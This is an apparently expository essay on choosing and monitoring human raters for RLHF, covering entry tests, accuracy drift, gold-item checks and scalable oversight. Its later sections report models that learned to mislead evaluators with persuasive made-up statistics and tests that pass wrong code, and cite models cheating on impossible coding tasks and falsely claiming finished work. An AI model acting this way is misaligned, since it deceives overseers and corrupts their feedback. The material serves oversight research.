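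The same comparison gives the developer a threshold. If the alternative is a teacher with accuracy P who charges C dollars, someone who charges c dollars is worth hiring only if their accuracy is at least

1/2 + (2P − 1)/2 × √(c/C).

For the 1-dollar teacher, the threshold is 73%. If the developer also spends 1 dollar per label on generating the outputs and running the software, the total costs per label are 2 and 4 dollars, and the threshold rises to 78% because the cheaper teacher now costs half as much as the other instead of a third. Both thresholds are higher than the break-even accuracy of 65% calculated earlier for adding a teacher to a team that is right 80% of the time. Above the break-even accuracy, a few more labels help at least a little, but to pass the thresholds here they must help more than spending the same money elsewhere.

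Cost matters less when time is short. If a model needs new comparisons by the end of the week and only a few accurate teachers are available, the developer may have to admit people below the cost threshold. The calculation also covers only random errors, and a team with a shared misconception is not worth hiring however low its price.

None of the three approaches requires a single mark for everything a teacher does. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) says that giving workers randomly selected questions often costs more than necessary, because it ignores what each worker knows. A chemist with no legal training might fail a general test but provide excellent labels on chemistry. Hazra and colleagues gave candidates separate tests for mathematics, physics and chemistry. But each separate score needs enough questions, and a 50-question test divided evenly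 among five subjects has only ten for each.

### Gates in use

According to Coyne, candidates in OpenAI's 2022 screening for InstructGPT flagged sensitive text in a small collection that the researchers had prepared, ranked model outputs, and wrote replies to sensitive prompts for the researchers to grade. OpenAI had a "soft" cut-off of 75% for agreement with its researchers, which suggests that it allowed exceptions. Chalkidis says OpenAI hired about 40 people.

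There was a good reason to make the 75% cut-off soft, since the researchers' own agreement on summaries was only 73%. Flagging sensitive text may be easier than judging summaries, in which case 75% is less demanding. Candidates also had to rate their own ability to recognise text that would be sensitive for different groups of people, which is weak evidence of accuracy. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which comparing workers with each other estimated their reliability much better than the workers' own opinions did.

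Meta used a multi-step assessment for Llama 2, a 2023 language model. Candidates answered questions about grammar, reading comprehension and sensitive topics, graded answers to prompts, and wrote their own answers. Chalkidis describes these steps but gives no pass marks, and notes that they applied to the people who wrote example answers. It is unclear whether the people who supplied Llama 2's roughly 1.4 million preference comparisons took the same tests.

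In *D2VBench*, Hao, Cao and colleagues (2026) screened the people who checked and edited a benchmark of everyday moral dilemmas. Candidates needed a master's degree, at least 85 out of 100 on a closed-book theory test, and a kappa above 0.75 with the experts' answers on 50 samples. They then took a training course, where they could repeat practice rounds until their answers were consistent enough, and finally labelled another 50 samples to the same standard.

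How hard it is to reach a kappa of 0.75 depends on the mix of samples. If there are two possible answers and each is correct half the time, a candidate must match the experts on 44 of the 50 samples. If only five samples have the rarer answer, they must match about 48. Even in the first case, someone who is right 90% of the time has a 77% chance of passing one such exam and a 59% chance of passing two. Hao and colleagues therefore probably turned away some good candidates, unless the training raised their accuracy. But the pass mark also keeps out most weaker candidates, since someone who is right 80% of the time would pass a single exam only about 10% of the time.

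The stated marks in these projects, and the 70% that *SemStyle* required on gold items during the work, all lie between 70% and 85%, but the tests differ more in difficulty than in percentage. A teacher who is right 70% of the time would pass the SafeTutors test 38% of the time, but would score at least 44 out of 50 only about once in 400 attempts.

Developers rarely explain such numbers. Hazra and colleagues call their pass rate typical of crowdsourced work but give no reason for choosing 80%, and Hao and colleagues justify neither the 85 points nor the kappa of 0.75. Coyne finds that technical reports on RLHF often explain their design choices only partly or not at all. The InstructGPT and Llama 2 entry tests are also several years old, and Chalkidis found nothing further in OpenAI's and Meta's reports on later models about how they selected teachers. Developers can find many precedents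 for a pass mark, but little evidence that any of them produced a better model.

### Easy tests and hard questions

A test score predicts a teacher's accuracy in training only if the test questions are about as hard as the training questions. The usual ways of choosing test questions, or gold items, tend to make them easier. *SemStyle* began with captions judged to be clear examples, revised or removed questions that workers consistently got wrong, and then added questions on which all three workers had agreed.

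Removing questions that most workers miss can remove errors from the answer key, and agreement is an easy way to find more gold items. But a question that most workers miss may also reveal a shared misconception, which removing the question would hide. The remaining questions are ones that ordinary workers can answer, so they are weak evidence of how a candidate will handle a close call.

Teachers in interactive training often have to judge close calls, as they did with both the backflip software and Tegen and colleagues' support vector machines. Suppose a teacher is right on 95% of clear questions and 60% of hard ones. This teacher will pass a test of ten clear questions 99% of the time. If 70% of the questions in training are hard, the teacher's accuracy there will be only about 70%. By the squared rule, the developer will need nearly five times as many labels as they would estimate from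 the test score.

Human agreement falls as questions become harder. If the errors of OpenAI's researchers were independent, their agreement on pairs of summaries implies that each was right about 89% of the time on the easiest pairs and 77% on the hardest, so a label on a hard pair carried half as much information as one on an easy pair. In SafeTutors, kappa was 0.03 to 0.06 lower for long conversations than for single questions, in all three subjects and for all three groups of people who checked the benchmark. Neither project measured teachers inside an interactive loop, so the size of the drop there is uncertain.

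The gap could be small where the pairs that are hard for the model are easy for a person. Mistakes can also do less harm when the two answers are almost equally good. But other pairs are hard because the answers look alike even though one is much better, such as a sound proof and a worthless one with a subtle flaw. A test without such pairs cannot show whether the teacher would notice such flaws.

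A developer can make the test more realistic by taking its questions from the training loop. The developer would save a random sample of the pairs that the software recently selected, ask experts to determine the correct answers, and test new candidates on these pairs. The pass mark would have to be lower because the questions are harder, and the experts would need longer to determine the answers.

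Scoring clear and hard questions separately also helps, because the developer can then estimate a candidate's accuracy in training by weighting each score by how often that kind of question occurs there. A candidate who scores 95% on clear questions and 60% on hard ones would have an estimated accuracy of 78% if training used equal numbers of each, and 70% if it used mostly hard ones. The test needs many hard questions for this to work. With only ten, a score of 60% could easily be 15 points too high or too low.

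## How accuracy falls during the work and how the fall is detected

An entry test measures a teacher once, and some teachers become less accurate after they pass. One crowd worker labelled the first 120 of 200 photographs almost perfectly and then became much less accurate. This worker would have got nearly full marks on a 50-question test at the start, so a higher pass mark would not have helped. A developer has to keep checking people while they work, but these checks are slow to reveal a fall in accuracy. If one question in twenty is a gold item, a teacher whose accuracy falls from 90% to 75% will give about 650 more answers before there is strong evidence of the fall.

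### Falls within a single session

For a dataset called CIFAR-10H, 2,571 people each sorted 200 small photographs into ten classes, such as cats and trucks. On average, they were right 94.9% of the time. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) compared each person's accuracy on the first hundred photographs with their accuracy on the second hundred, and found 18 people whose accuracy had dropped by more than ten percentage points. Other people stayed accurate on the same photographs, so harder photographs do not explain the drops. Luck probably explains only a few of them. If all 2,571 people had been right 95% of the time throughout, one or two would have shown such a drop by chance, although less accurate people would add some more.

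Accuracy fell in different ways. One person's accuracy dropped briefly to about 15% halfway through, then returned to its earlier level. Another person improved at first, stayed almost perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered. A few of the 18 were close to chance level for most of the session, which looks more like random clicking than drift.

Nine of the 18 people passed the dataset's attention checks. Each person answered ten checks, scattered among the photographs, and needed at least eight right to reach the 75% pass mark. Ten checks are too few to catch a decline that starts halfway, because someone who gets the first five right and then has an 80% chance on each of the other five will still pass 94% of the time.

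### Fatigue, practice and shifting criteria

Fatigue is the most obvious cause of drift, and some of the clearest figures come from medicine. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. They also used a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, which compared each draft with the version a senior colleague had approved. The drafts became less similar to the approved versions over the working day. They recovered somewhat around midday, but less so towards the end of the week.

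The second study measured how similar two texts were, which is only loosely related to diagnostic accuracy. When Mou and colleagues converted the study's fatigue pattern to a realistic range of accuracy, the changes were too small to affect their system's decisions, so they exaggerated them for their experiments. A real pattern of fatigue can therefore make little difference to how a developer should use someone's answers.

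Accuracy can also rise with practice, and a teacher's criteria can change without any loss of effort. For example, someone sorting comments into negative and neutral might at first label plain reports of bad news neutral, as the instructions require, but start labeling them negative after several hundred comments. Rest will not correct this change, nor will it help if scores fall because the model has improved and its output has become harder to judge.

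*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) simulated teachers whose mood and tiredness varied over the day, with tiredness lowering their performance by 2% or 4%. The program that chose which teacher to ask each question received fewer wrong labels when it considered mood and tiredness as well as past accuracy, although the trained models improved less noticeably. The simulation assumed that tiredness causes errors, so its results are not evidence for that claim. They suggest that even a small effect could be worth using if the developer could measure tiredness, which is much harder with remote workers than in a simulation.

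### Three teachers over ten weeks

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed a small team for longer. Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to judge. All three were native speakers who had practised on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements before starting.

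Their agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh, or from about 94% to about 70% in raw agreement. More than half of the fall happened between the fourth and fifth batches. Kappa for the whole project was still 0.76, which is excellent by a common convention, so a developer who looked only at the overall figure would have missed the decline.

The students also gave the same label in longer runs as the work went on. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the practice round to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, and the increase was clearest for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot. However, tweets in random order would produce runs of about 1.6 with the final mix of labels, and a small change in that mix, such as a student calling more tweets neutral, could account for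 much of the remaining difference.

Speed did not predict agreement. The students' median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in the practice round to less than 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but they sped up mostly in the early batches, when they still agreed well. They also spent about as long on tweets they later disagreed about as on the others. A developer who suspended teachers for becoming faster might therefore lose people who were faster because they had learned the task.

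Agreement depended most on how close together in time the three students labelled the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of one another and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first and last labels. The researchers suggest that people who work at the same time apply the same criteria. They also note that the later batches coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, when the students spread the work over many days.

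This explanation is plausible, but the students also labelled the early batches close together in time, so the effect of the time gap is hard to separate from fatigue. Three students who labelled the same tweet within a minute might have been sitting in the same room and talking, although the software did not show them each other's labels. If they talked, the high early agreement would partly reflect copying, and the true decline would be smaller than the measured one. The study had no gold items, so it could measure whether the students agreed but not whether they were right.

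### Teachers who stay steady

A much larger study, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2017), found instead that workers' quality stayed very stable when they repeated the same task for weeks or months. It analyzed about nine million labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. When the researchers varied the quality they required, workers above the new standard carried on as before, and those below it tended to leave rather than improve. The researchers could predict a worker's long-term quality from their first five tasks.

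These findings can be reconciled with the CIFAR-10H figures, in which more than 99% of people lost no more than ten points. Crowd workers can stop when they are tired or bored, and those who stay for months are probably suited to the work. But the Setswana students had to finish a fixed number of tweets during a busy term. Drift is therefore likely to be a bigger problem with quotas, long shifts or small teams that cannot replace anyone.

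The stable workers also strengthen the case for a good entry test. If most people keep the accuracy they start with, the test remains informative for a long time, and later checks are mainly needed to find the few whose accuracy collapses. Checking everyone very heavily would mostly confirm what the developer already knew.

### Strain that affects everyone in the same way

Some annotation work exposes people to descriptions of violence, abuse or suicide for hours at a time. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that prolonged strain might change which chatbot replies teachers prefer. They expect strained teachers to favour replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval over ones that soon turn to practical advice, especially when the user is in distress. If many teachers work under the same conditions, their preferences might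 shift in the same direction.

The researchers describe the effect with a simple formula. If a fraction f of the answers come from strained teachers, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting reply by δ, then

observed preference = original preference + f × δ.

In one of their examples, a fifth of the answers come from strained teachers and δ is 15 percentage points. The comforting reply then wins 53% of comparisons instead of 50%, and the reward model scores it 0.12 points higher. With the penalty weight of 0.1 from the earlier sycophancy example, a chatbot that initially gave the two replies equally often would give the comforting one 77% of the time after training.

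More answers from the same teachers would not remove this shift. They would also provide less information than their number suggests, because people who share working conditions tend to give similar answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 teachers in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent teachers. The correlation makes any estimate of the shift less precise, but it does not make the shift larger.

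Agreement checks could miss such a change. Suppose two teachers each choose the comforting reply half the time, independently of each other, so they agree on 50% of comparisons. If strain leads both to choose it 65% of the time, their agreement rises to 54.5% even though both have drifted.

Nobody has yet shown that this happens to people who compare chatbot replies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk rely on evidence of strain among content moderators and safety labellers, and describe their own figures as illustrative. A chatbot may also sound comforting because its developer wanted it to. It can be unclear which preference is mistaken, since a person in distress may need comfort before advice.

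A developer could test the idea by recording how much distressing material each teacher has seen and comparing the teacher's earlier and later choices on the same kinds of prompt. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that stable choices would count against their hypothesis, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions. The developer could also give teachers comparisons that a rested group has already judged, because a shift shared by the teachers would appear as a growing difference from that group's answers.

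### How long a fall goes unnoticed

Hidden gold items are the most direct way to detect a fall in accuracy. After each one, the developer calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far at a lower accuracy divided by their probability at the teacher's earlier accuracy. If the lower accuracy is 75% and the earlier one was 90%, a ratio of 20 means that the results are 20 times as probable at 75% as at 90%.

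A wrong answer multiplies the ratio by 0.25/0.10, or 2.5, because a teacher at 75% makes two and a half times as many mistakes. A right answer multiplies it by 0.75/0.90, or about 0.83. Working with logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the average evidence from each gold item after the fall is

0.25 × ln 2.5 + 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.90) = 0.0923.

The number of gold items needed is about ln 20 / 0.0923, or 32. If 5% of questions are gold, the teacher will have given about 650 answers by then. The exact average is closer to 37 gold items. The formula slightly underestimates the delay because the last wrong answer usually carries the ratio past 20.

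A lifetime average reacts even more slowly, and the delay grows with the length of the teacher's good record. If a teacher has answered 500 gold items at 90% accuracy and then falls to 75%, the overall score takes another 250 gold items to drop to 85%. If 5% of items are gold, the teacher gives 5,000 answers in that time.

Other checks can replace or supplement gold items. When errors are random, showing the same question twice works about as well as using gold items. A teacher who is 90% accurate gives the same answer both times in 82% of cases, and one who is 75% accurate does so in about 63%. The table applies the same formula to four kinds of check.

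| Check | Needs an expert's answer | Checks needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| Gold item with a correct key | Yes | 32 |
| Repeated question, both answers given after the fall | No | 28 |
| Repeated question, first answer given before the fall | No | 70 |
| Answer reviewed by one researcher who is right 84% of the time | Yes | 111 |

Repeating questions works less well when teachers make the same mistake each time, and it doesn't work if they remember their first answer. Reviewing a random sample of ordinary answers avoids both problems and tests teachers on questions as hard as their real work. But the reviewer's own errors hide much of the fall in accuracy. The 84% in the table is the accuracy implied by the OpenAI researchers' agreement on summaries, and with a reviewer that accurate, a developer needs more than three times as many checks as with an error-free answer key.

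Developers often combine several kinds of check. In an example from *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), people answered batches of 40 questions about how offensive tweets were. Each batch contained one instruction to give a particular answer, two repeated questions and two tweets whose ratings the researchers considered obvious. The researchers dropped any batch with two or more failures, which removed 12% of the data.

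Five checks per batch cannot measure accuracy well. A teacher who passes each check 90% of the time would lose 8% of batches, while one who passes 75% of the time would lose only 37%. The researchers may have discarded 12% of batches because a few teachers were very careless, but chance alone would produce the same rate if every teacher passed between 87% and 88% of the checks. *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) describes a lighter routine. Every few batches, the researchers looked at the quality of three teachers' work and the time it took, and hired new people to redo the work if alpha, the measure similar to kappa, fell below 0.3.

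### The price of noticing sooner

The calculation above starts the test at the moment accuracy falls, which a developer cannot know. In practice, the developer can keep a running count, adding 5 points for each wrong gold answer and subtracting 1 for each right one, because five right answers almost exactly cancel one wrong one. The count never goes below zero, and an alarm at 17 points corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 20.

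This count detects a fall from 90% to 75% after about 27 gold items on average, even if it stood at zero when the fall began. It is faster than the simple test because a few lucky answers cannot build up credit to offset later mistakes. But if the count runs indefinitely, it will eventually raise a false alarm about a good teacher. The table shows how the delay and the false alarms depend on the share of gold items and the alarm point. An alarm point of 26 corresponds to a ratio of 100.

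| Share of gold items | Alarm at | Answers given between the fall and the alarm | Answers between false alarms, for a teacher who stays at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 | 540 | 7,500 |
| 5% | 26 | 900 | 44,000 |
| 10% | 17 | 270 | 3,800 |
| 10% | 26 | 450 | 22,000 |
| 20% | 26 | 225 | 11,000 |

Suppose 40 good teachers each give 1,000 answers a week. If 5% of the questions are gold questions and the alarm threshold is 17, the developer investigates about five false alarms a week. Raising the threshold to 26 reduces this to about one, but a real fall in accuracy then affects 360 more answers before it is detected. Doubling the share of gold questions makes up for the extra delay, but one question in ten then produces no new training data.

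The best share of gold depends on how often teachers' accuracy falls. Suppose it falls from 90% to 75% once in every n answers, on a team that is otherwise right 90% of the time. By the squared rule, each answer given before the alarm adds only 0.16 of a perfect label to the team's data, compared with 0.64 before the fall. If a gold item costs as much as an ordinary answer, the combined loss is smallest when the share of gold items is about

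√(20 / n).

The formula gives 4.5% for one fall in accuracy per 10,000 answers and 9% for one per 2,500. It assumes random errors and leaves out false alarms and the effect of wrong answers on later questions. A developer whose model updates after every answer would therefore want more gold questions than the formula gives.

Smaller falls take much longer to detect. With the alarm set at 17, a teacher's drop from 90% to 85% goes unnoticed for about 96 gold items, or more than 1,900 answers if 5% of the items are gold. A smaller fall does less damage per answer, but a slow decline can go from 90% to 80% before anyone reacts. The developer can run a second count designed for smaller falls, but this produces more false alarms.

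### Estimating accuracy as it changes

A developer can also estimate each teacher's current accuracy continuously instead of waiting for an alarm. *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010) describes one way to do this. The software keeps many guesses about how accurate a teacher is now. After each answer, it gives more weight to the guesses that fit the evidence and lets all of them shift slightly, since the teacher may have changed. Older results gradually lose influence, so the estimate soon drops if a previously accurate teacher gets worse.

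The researchers used these estimates to choose whom to ask next, and got more accurate labels than by asking everyone and taking a majority vote. Their method tracked accuracy quite well without any gold items, because it inferred the likely correct answers from the teachers' responses. This saves money as long as the teachers drift separately, but if they all drift together, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect they might, the inferred answers will drift too.

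Mou and colleagues built a newer system that chooses, for each question, between a person's answer and a model's. The best rule is to use the person's answer whenever their current chance of being right is at least as high as the model's confidence in its top answer. The system estimates the person's chance with a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. The network uses the current item and whether the person's most recent checked answer was right.

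The researchers tested the new system with simulated people whose accuracy followed the curves of three CIFAR-10H workers. For the worker whose accuracy collapsed after 120 photographs, a system that ignored time was right 90.4% of the time, and the new system was right 93.7% of the time. The gains for the other two workers were about 2 points and 1 point. Replaying the workers' real answers gave similar gains, although with only 200 answers per worker, the smallest gain could have been due to chance.

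Most of the improvement came from knowing when in the session each decline usually occurred. Removing all information about whether recent answers were right lowered the system's accuracy by no more than 0.36 points. The simulated people's accuracy followed the same curve in training and testing, which is unlikely with real teachers. When the researchers added an unexpected drop to the curve, information about recent answers became more useful, but it still added only about half a point. A developer who knows that a team tends to tire after two hours could still place more gold items after that point, as long as teachers cannot predict where they will appear.

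Mou and colleagues point out that a system that stops asking a tired person questions cannot detect when the person recovers, and they suggest still asking an occasional question. In training, gold items would suit this purpose because the answers need not affect the model.

### Checks without an answer key

Methods that need a correct answer do not suit a project that asks people for their own opinions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes one such project, which built Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons collected in 2025 from 3,603 people in five countries. Participants chose the best of four chatbot replies in conversations of several turns, and were told to rely only on personal preference. The researchers therefore checked whether people were paying attention, and removed more than 350 who had failed several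 checks.

Everyone began with ten training tasks. About 9.4% of the tasks in this phase were attention tests, in which only one of the four replies was relevant. For example, the prompt might ask for a school science essay, and the three irrelevant replies would be a recipe, a joke and something about booking a cruise. Anyone who failed two of these tests was removed. Each group of 500 people from one country and language also had to pass 85% of its tests before it could move on.

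With ten tasks each, people saw only about one attention test on average. If the tests were spread at random, someone who clicked without reading had about a 15% chance of failing two. The group rule measured overall attention better because it drew on several hundred tests, but it could not identify who was careless. A group in which one person in five clicked at random would still reach 85% if everyone else passed every test.

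The researchers therefore also asked people to explain their choices in writing. Trained auditors rated explanations from more than 1,000 conversations as high, medium or low quality, and a group could proceed only if at least 85% of its explanations were rated medium or high. After the training phase, people had to explain 28% of their choices. The researchers removed anyone who repeatedly gave poor explanations, pasted in the same text, or seemed to be using an AI tool to write them.

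A written explanation shows much more than a passed attention test, because the writer has to refer to the replies. It is less useful for detecting a change of criteria, because someone can give sensible reasons for preferring a short answer today and a long one next week. Explanations also take time to write and read, and because the auditors needed them in English, the researchers may have found it harder to recruit people with less education outside English-speaking countries.

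Half of the participants made no more than 67 comparisons. With 5% gold, the running count needs 540 answers to detect a fall, so most people would have finished before it could detect one. For a large team of short-term teachers, a developer gets more from careful screening at the start and checks on the whole group. Tests for individual drift are more useful with a small team that stays for months.

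## When the model's output becomes too hard for the teacher to judge

Ten computing and engineering students misjudged 31% of the programs that a language model wrote before RLHF and 46% of those it wrote afterwards. The students had passed a screening, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. Fatigue or shifting criteria are unlikely to explain the difference, because the researchers assigned the problems at random and did not tell the students which version of the model had written each program.

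A teacher's accuracy can fall because the model has taken on longer and harder work, which needs more skill or time to check. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise (cited in Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026).

Accuracy can also fall because training on approval favours whatever looks right to the teacher. Suppose a model makes two kinds of mistake equally often, and the teacher notices 90% of one kind and 20% of the other. At first the teacher notices 55% of all mistakes. Training discourages the mistakes the teacher notices, and once the more obvious kind has disappeared, the teacher notices only 20% of the remaining mistakes.

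### Convincing wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of training on approval by having people judge a model's answers to the same questions before and after RLHF. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In another, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

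The researchers knew the right answers because several people had settled each reading question without a time limit, and each programming problem came with an average of 34 tests. For the reading task, they trained one model on people's ratings of similar arguments and another on chatbot users' general preferences. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. The students checked programs in a similar way, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests each time.

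| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

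Real correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. In programming, approval and the error rate both rose by about 14 points, so nearly all the new errors must have been approvals of wrong programs. By the squared rule, the fall in the students' accuracy from 68.7% to 54.3% means a developer would need about 19 times as many of their judgments to learn the same thing. In the first reading case, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than right, and collecting more of their judgments would have made matters worse.

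Training had made the models better at arguing for wrong answers. Their arguments contained more convincing made-up statistics and supported one answer throughout, whereas the untrained model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. The trained models' programs were harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote. One of these passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% but failed the student's first test.

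When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for real correctness, correctness rose and people's approval of wrong answers rose much less than before, so the reward was the main cause of the problem. But this is an early result from models with 7 billion parameters. The evaluators also worked under tight time limits, and two simple tests are only a stand-in for human ratings.

Later work makes it plausible that RLHF also lowers human accuracy in other settings, but it doesn't repeat the before-and-after comparison. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people who evaluated chatbot answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which a model can supply without being right. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding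 tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples, but they add that many such errors are fairly easy to catch. How much RLHF lowers human accuracy on current models' output is therefore uncertain.

### Working out what the evaluator believed

A teacher's mistaken feedback can still be useful if the developer knows what the teacher thought they saw. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. Ordinary training would reward the hand for hovering there. A developer who knows that the evaluators believed they saw a grasp can reward grasping instead.

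In their theory, a person values a behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand grasps the ball. The true value and the feedback use the same weights but different descriptions of what happened:

true value = sum of (feature actually present × weight)

feedback = sum of (feature the person believes is present × weight).

The developer knows the feedback and, by assumption, the person's beliefs, so it can solve for the weights and apply them to what really happened. This does not always give a single answer. Suppose the person values both grasping and gentleness, and believes that every grasp they see is gentle. A score of 1 then shows only that the two weights add to 1. If they also see what they believe is a rough grasp and score it 0.3, the weights must be 0.3 for grasping and 0.7 for gentleness. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the person's beliefs about what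 they are shown vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

Teachers would then not need to be accurate about what happened, as long as their feedback reflected what they value. But the developer must know what the teacher believed and which features were actually present. Software can check whether a simulated hand touches a ball, but it often cannot check whether a long argument contains a subtle error. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to approximate people's beliefs, but have not tested the idea.

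### Gold items that stay easy

An entry test cannot detect this fall in accuracy. Wen and colleagues screened candidates on ten items each, keeping 35 of 45 for the reading task and 10 of 20 for programming. They removed people who agreed blindly with the model or worked carelessly, but the remaining evaluators still made more errors on the trained models' output. Students retested on programs from before RLHF would probably still have scored about 69%, while their accuracy on current programs was 54%.

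Agreement checks and repeated questions would probably miss this problem too, because a persuasive argument can mislead many teachers in the same way and can mislead the same teacher twice. A check on effort would not help either, since the students wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs.

Gold items taken from the training loop and settled by experts, which fix the problem of easy entry tests, also work here if the developer keeps renewing them. The developer would need about 66 such items to detect a fall in teacher accuracy from 69% to 54%, by the likelihood-ratio calculation used for drift. The developer can pool results across teachers because the same output misleads most of them (nine of the ten students made more errors after RLHF). A team of 40 would need fewer than two items each, provided they answered different ones.

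Old gold items are still useful for comparison. If a teacher's score falls only on the new items, the output has become harder to judge. If it falls on both, the teacher has probably changed.

The time required per teacher depends on how many teachers share each item. If three experts spend an hour each on a program that a teacher judges in ten minutes, settling it takes as much time as 18 ordinary judgments. That is less than half a judgment per teacher when 40 teachers share the item, but six per teacher in a team of three. The experts also have to work quickly, because if they take a month to settle an item, the model will have changed by the time they finish.

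Experts can be misled too, and Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check their own model may overlook the problem. Experts can reduce this risk by working out the answer before they read the model's argument. They can also judge the output in smaller pieces. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) collected gold labels for 1,918 individual sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, because whole answers were harder to label reliably. A developer who does this must still check whether the answer as a whole is misleading.

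### When no expert can settle the answer

Renewing gold items stops working when the experts' judgment is unreliable. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that expert judgment is unreliable for much of the AI safety research that developers hope AI systems will do. For example, an experiment might show that a small model behaves honestly, and someone must then judge how far the result applies to a larger one. There is no agreed method for deciding this, and the researchers expect people to make systematic errors on such questions.

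They conclude that human approval does not establish correctness on these tasks, partly because training on approval leaves in place the errors that reviewers miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. And a reviewer can approve ten papers individually without noticing that all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption.

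Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. A panel of those physicists would have settled a gold item in favour of the aether, and any teacher who doubted it would have failed the gate. Experiments eventually corrected the physicists. Bowkis and colleagues think safety research cannot rely on the same process, because a developer might discover the error only after releasing a dangerous system.

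The argument is theoretical and does not apply to most everyday training. The researchers say that people can reliably judge some tasks, such as ordinary writing, even though nobody can write down exact criteria. For harder tasks, they suggest testing supervision methods on questions that experts can answer but the teachers cannot, or on finished research that appeared too late to be in the model's training data. These tests can show a developer whether a form of help makes teachers more accurate, but the developer must then assume that it works equally well where nobody knows the answer.

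### Critiques and debate

The simplest form of help is a critique, in which another AI model points out possible flaws and the teacher checks them. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Their experiments used weaker AI models instead of people as judges. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct.

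In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. The share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they didn't reject many more of the right ones. The result is encouraging because approval of wrong solutions is the kind of error that grew in Wen and colleagues' experiment. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

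The other two pairings gained nothing. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked fewer claims after seeing a critique. If people behave similarly, a teacher who simply trusts the critic will be only as accurate as the critic. A developer that uses critiques should therefore test teachers with critiques provided, including some false ones.

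In a debate, two AI models defend opposite answers and the teacher picks the winner. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people, on scientific topics that few non-experts know. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which the researchers use to imitate ordinary RLHF, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

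An accuracy of 57.6% is still so low that, by the squared rule, it takes about 43 judgments to equal one from a perfect teacher. Groups that weighted votes by confidence reached 65.3%, which lowers the number to about 11, but each group decision requires several people.

The developer could also keep only the confident answers. In a larger pool of participants who had read a debate, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 75.0% among the 28% of answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. By the squared rule, those answers alone carry about a third more information than the full set does with equal weights. However, this filter could fail once the model has been trained on human approval. In the reading task, Wen and colleagues found that RLHF increased the number of wrong answers that people approved with complete confidence.

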